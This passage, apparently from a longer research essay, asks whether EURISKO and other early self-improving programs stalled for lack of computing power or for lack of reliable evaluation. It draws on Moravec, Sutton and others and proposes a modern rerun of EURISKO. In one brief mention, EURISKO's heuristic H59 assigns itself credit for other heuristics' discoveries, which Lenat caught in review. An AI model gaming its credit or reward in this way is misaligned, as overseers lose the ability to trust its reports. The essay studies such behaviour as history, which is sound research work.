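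The argument becomes circular if a test is called informative only after the method has succeeded. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how well early scores predict later results. "Huxley-Gödel Machine" did this by comparing agents' scores with the eventual success of their descendants. If the narrower claim is right, systems with more predictive scores should gain more from additional computing power. Researchers could test this by measuring how predictive each system's scores are in short runs and then giving every system the same increase.

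## Was it lack of computing power instead?

Differences in computing power weaken the comparison of the seven cases. For about 30 years, chess programs ran on much faster computers than most other AI programs. If EURISKO never had enough computing power, its lack of progress is weak evidence about how well it tested its changes.

### The case for raw power

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with early aviation. Flying with a weak engine is extremely difficult, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers can then learn from aircraft that fly badly, which is quicker than working out the ideal wing in theory. He believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the computing power to run them.

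Moravec estimated the shortage of computing power by comparing computers with human vision. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed about 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a picture of a million points, such as subtracting the average brightness around each point. He estimated that human vision carries out 10,000 such operations every second, so the PDP-10 was about 1.6 million times too slow to match it.

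He also expected the gains from extra computing power to compound. Researchers could compare methods that had been too slow to try, and the better ones would speed up the next round of research. He expected the early results to be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement".

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explained why decades of faster computers had not tested this idea. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew about 100,000-fold, but a typical AI program still had only about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), because laboratories had bought more, cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers for the publicity. When playing chess, Deep Blue was as powerful as a general-purpose computer running at about three million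 MIPS.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a similar conclusion from the history of the field. He argued that researchers usually work as if computing power were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and methods based on search and learning overtake these programs as computers improve. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, for example, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

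EURISKO searched and learned, but it also relied heavily on hand-written knowledge. It included very general methods, such as hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score. Lenat reports that these rarely produced anything useful, and that it was usually more efficient to write a specific heuristic than to spend the extra time on a general one. That choice makes sense on a slow computer, but the general methods might have been good enough on a fast one.

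Lenat's estimates also show how much a faster machine could help. If each level, from concepts to heuristics to heuristics about heuristics, takes ten times as much work to test as the one below, a computer 100,000 times as fast could test rules five levels higher in the same time. In chip design, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and Lenat wrote that a rate of one in a billion would have made the task unsuitable for automation in the 1980s. A program running 100,000 times as fast could find designs as rare as one in 50 million as often as EURISKO found interesting ones.

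### An objection from 1976

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, calls the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false". The writer doubted that the ideas of the time would guarantee human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, but agreed that the shortest route to it might include Moravec's million-fold increase.

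The reply also suggested a test. If researchers knew how to solve vision by brute force, they could demonstrate it on a single picture and wait for the answer. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture fully, and a newer model would need about nine hours.

This argument applies to any program whose only fault is slowness, but waiting is practical only for short tasks. On a machine a million times too slow, a one-second task takes 12 days and a one-day task takes about 2,700 years. Self-improvement is a long task because each change builds on earlier ones, so EURISKO's 1,300 hours on the fleet game may have been too few to show what it could do.

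Lack of computing power is a hard explanation to refute, because when a program fails on one machine, its defenders can always ask for a faster one. In 1976 Moravec thought that about a million times the power of a PDP-10 would be enough for human-level performance, and that it would be affordable in about ten years. In 1998 he put the requirement at 100 million MIPS, roughly a hundred times his earlier estimate, and expected home computers to reach it before 2030.

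Blaming the hardware could also hide other faults. Gabriel (2024), in *AI*, a talk on his career as a Lisp programmer, recalls that many researchers of the early 1970s complained about slow computers, which limited them to toy problems. They gave less attention to the possibility that they had guessed wrong about how to solve those problems. They judged success largely by "knowing it when I see it", so a disappointing result did not clearly show which guess had failed.

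Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where a program can compare its output with the result of a game, a known transcript or a labelled picture. They are good evidence that extra computing power helps when a program can score its own attempts, but they do not show whether it helps programs that lack a reliable score, which are the ones in dispute.

### EURISKO's 1,300 hours on a faster machine

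EURISKO could have run only 2,600 to 39,000 battles in 1,300 hours of processor time, even if it did nothing else, because each battle took two to 30 minutes. Moravec estimates that chess programs on general-purpose computers use about 16,000 instructions per position. A 1 MIPS machine could examine about 60 positions per second, or roughly 290 million in 1,300 hours. Deep Thought, with its special-purpose hardware, would have examined more than three trillion in the same time.

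However, evaluating a position only helps a chess program choose one move, while a battle tests a whole fleet. The closest equivalent to a battle in chess is a full game between two versions of a program. With 66 moves per side and three minutes per move, such a game takes 6.6 hours, so 1,300 hours would allow fewer than 200 games. By this measure, testing one of EURISKO's fleets took less time than testing a change to a chess program.

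Chess programs of that period played better on faster computers, without any change to their code, because they could search deeper. A faster computer would have let EURISKO try more changes, but it would still have had to find good ones and recognise them.

Gabriel estimates that his home computer is ten thousand times as fast as a PDP-10. If EURISKO's Xerox 1100 ran at about 1 MIPS, like other AI machines of its time, later computers could have repeated the fleet run in these times:

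| Computer | Speed | Time for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI machine, 1960 to 1990 | 1 MIPS | 1,300 hours |
| AI machine, 1994 | 30 MIPS | 43 hours |
| AI machine, 1998 | 500 MIPS | 2.6 hours |
| Gabriel's home computer, 2024 | About 10,000 MIPS | 8 minutes |
| A machine 100,000 times as fast | 100,000 MIPS | 47 seconds |

By 1998 the run would have fitted into an afternoon, but it also included Lenat's reviews. At one for every 12 hours of machine time, there were about 108 of them. Suppose each took half an hour, or 54 hours in all. If the computing takes M hours on the old machine, the reviews take R hours and the new machine is s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

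(M + R)/(M/s + R).

With M = 1,300, R = 54 and s = 100,000, this is only about 25, because nearly all the remaining time is review.

Extra computing power might have made some of the reviews unnecessary, though. Lenat writes that he occasionally noticed flaws in EURISKO's design rules that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" before the program corrected them. Those reviews saved machine time, so a machine with plenty of time to spare could have done without them. The benefit depends heavily on how many reviews remain:

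| Reviews still needed | Hours of review | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 54 | 25 times |
| 54 | 27 | 50 times |
| 10 | 5 | 270 times |
| None | 0 | More than 100,000 times |

In other reviews, Lenat did work that machine time could not replace. He recognised the value of some designs that EURISKO had underrated, and he caught H59 assigning itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Nobody knows how many of the 108 reviews were of this kind, so we cannot tell from the table which row applies to EURISKO.

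### When a faster computer gives a better test

When a test runs automatically and its only fault is noise, a lack of reliable evaluation amounts to a lack of computing power, because a faster computer can repeat the test until the result is clear. Computing power can also make up for poor proposals if the test is automatic. In another EURISKO task, simulated animals competed, and the fittest produced mutated offspring. Lenat reports that the animals hardly improved when the mutations were random. EURISKO then learned which changes tended to go together, so a single generation could produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears. Progress became rapid, although the simulation still did the testing.

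If a better animal needs five particular changes at once, each with a one in 20 chance of occurring, random mutation will produce such an animal about once in 20⁵ = 3.2 million offspring. A computer 100,000 times as fast could test that many in the time the old computer took to test 32. In a case like this, faster hardware could substitute for EURISKO's heuristics.

The explanations differ when a test needs something other than computation. James Gibbons, the chip expert who worked with EURISKO, would not have judged its devices any faster if the program had run on a faster computer. Lenat also points out that people operate most scientific instruments by hand and read the results themselves, so a faster computer would not speed up laboratory work either.

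The explanations also differ when a test is biased, because a faster computer would not correct the bias. A faster search may even need a more accurate test than a slow one, because it can look for rarer designs. Suppose a test never rejects a good chip design but wrongly accepts one bad design in 1,000. When one candidate in 500 is good, the test accepts about one bad design for every two good ones. When only one in 50 million is good, it accepts about 50,000 bad designs for each good one. At a minute per design, an expert would need more than 800 hours to check them all, so the search would be useful only with a much stricter test.

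### Different results on the same hardware

Comparing programs that ran on similar machines can help separate the explanations. In 1958 IBM had Alex Bernstein's chess program and Samuel's checkers program, both of which ran on an IBM 704. Moravec writes that Bernstein's program "played atrociously", while Samuel's program, which adjusted its own scoring, beat Robert Nealey, whom Moravec describes as Connecticut's checkers champion. Friedberg also used an IBM 704 for the learning machine that took longer to produce working programs than pure chance would have.

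Slow hardware did not stop every program from improving itself. Samuel's checkers program had a more informative test than Friedberg's machine. But checkers is simpler than chess, and writing programs, the task of Friedberg's machine, is very different from both, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in their results came from the tests.

EURISKO offers a closer comparison, because the same program worked on several tasks. It did well at designing fleets and chips but found no powerful new heuristics in mathematics. It ran for about 500 hours on mathematics, 1,300 on fleets, and about ten times as long on chips as on fleets. EURISKO therefore did worst on the task with the least computing time, which seems at first to support the compute-scarcity explanation.

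However, the 1,300 hours cover preparation for two tournaments, and the first winning fleet took only part of that time. Lenat's record for the energy gun shows that he entered it on 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. One machine running day and night for a month would run for about 720 hours. Lenat sometimes used more than one machine, but he also describes running them overnight. The first fleet may therefore have taken about as much computing as the mathematics did. Lenat may also have given more time to the tasks that were going well, in which case success led to more computing rather than the other way round.

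The fleet task had an automatic test that the mathematics task lacked, so the comparison favours evaluation as the explanation. It is not conclusive, because mathematicians may already have found most of the useful heuristics, as Lenat suggested.

### After 1990

Moravec reports that from 1990 the computing power available to individual AI programs doubled every year. The results he lists are programs that read text and recognised speech, robots that drove across country, and EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture. This fits his prediction that old ideas would start to work once computers were fast enough.

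Many of the programs on Moravec's list relied on learning. Early programs for reading printed text used hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The speech recogniser Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Extra computing power let such programs use many more examples with known answers. None of the programs on the list rewrote its own rules as EURISKO did.

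Few people seem to have tried to build self-modifying programs on the faster machines, so the absence of such programs is not good evidence against the compute-scarcity explanation. Haase wrote that AM's apparent promise had not been fulfilled by 1987. He added that researchers usually abandoned AI projects after brief attention and a handful of examples, and that Lenat's effort to explain AM's problems was unusual.

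Funding also fell at a bad time. Gabriel dates the second "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and public interest, to 1988, just before the hardware began to improve. He notes that university funding falls during these periods but does not disappear, so a determined group could probably have continued. But a researcher choosing a project in the 1990s had good reason to prefer speech recognition, which was making progress, to a kind of program that had stalled.

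Self-modifying programs have made progress again in recent years. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, had far more computing power than EURISKO, but it also had a language model to propose changes and hundreds of programming tasks with automatic tests. Its success therefore can't show which of these EURISKO needed most.

The improvement in proposals depended on fast, automatic evaluation as well as on fast computers. Nobody could have trained the language model on the machines of 1981, so a supporter of the compute-scarcity explanation can reasonably count it as a result of computing power. Sutton names learning, along with search, as one of the two methods that seem to benefit without limit from more computation. But a language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text and comparing its prediction with the actual text, and this comparison is automatic and takes very little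 time.

### EURISKO's code and the missing experiment

The most direct test would be to run EURISKO on a modern computer. For four decades this was almost impossible, because Lenat did not share the source code and later said he had not kept a copy.

Lenat's thesis named the files that contained AM. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the pseudonymous programmer White_Flame reports searching for those names in November 2023 and finding the files in SAILDART, an online archive of old files from Stanford. Lenat's directory also contained EURISKO and files for the fleet game. A password had protected the directory until Lenat's death.

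Another user then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" in Medley, a revived version of the LISP system it was written for. White_Flame's account does not mention a long run or any new discoveries, so it does not show what EURISKO would do with a thousand times as much computing power as Lenat gave it.

Mathematics would be a better subject for such a run than the fleet game. The game has an automatic test, so both explanations predict that more computing would produce better fleets. In mathematics they predict different results:

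| Measurement in a long mathematics run | If speed was the obstacle | If evaluation was the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Useful new heuristics | Keep appearing | Become rare after the early gains |
| EURISKO's ratings and mathematicians' ratings | Continue to agree | Move further apart |
| Effect of better ratings with the same computing time | Small | Large |

Even these results could have other causes. Useful heuristics might become rare because set theory has few left to find, or because EURISKO's way of representing mathematics rules them out. The last row is the most informative because only the evaluation changes. If expert ratings greatly improved the results, poor evaluation must have been at least part of the problem.

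On a computer 100,000 times as fast, the original 500 hours of mathematics would take 18 seconds, and a run a thousand times as long would take five hours. A long unattended run might fail, though. Lenat reports that after EURISKO discovered atoms, the basic data objects of LISP, it could destroy its own working environment by overwriting part of them. He says this was hard to prevent. The experimenters would need to save copies regularly and restart the program after each failure.

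People would also have to judge the results. Suppose mathematicians rated 200 late concepts from the short run and 200 from the long one, without knowing which run each concept came from. By the formula 16σ²/Δ², this would be enough to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in the share of good concepts. At five minutes per concept, the ratings would take 33 hours, more than six times as long as the two runs combined.
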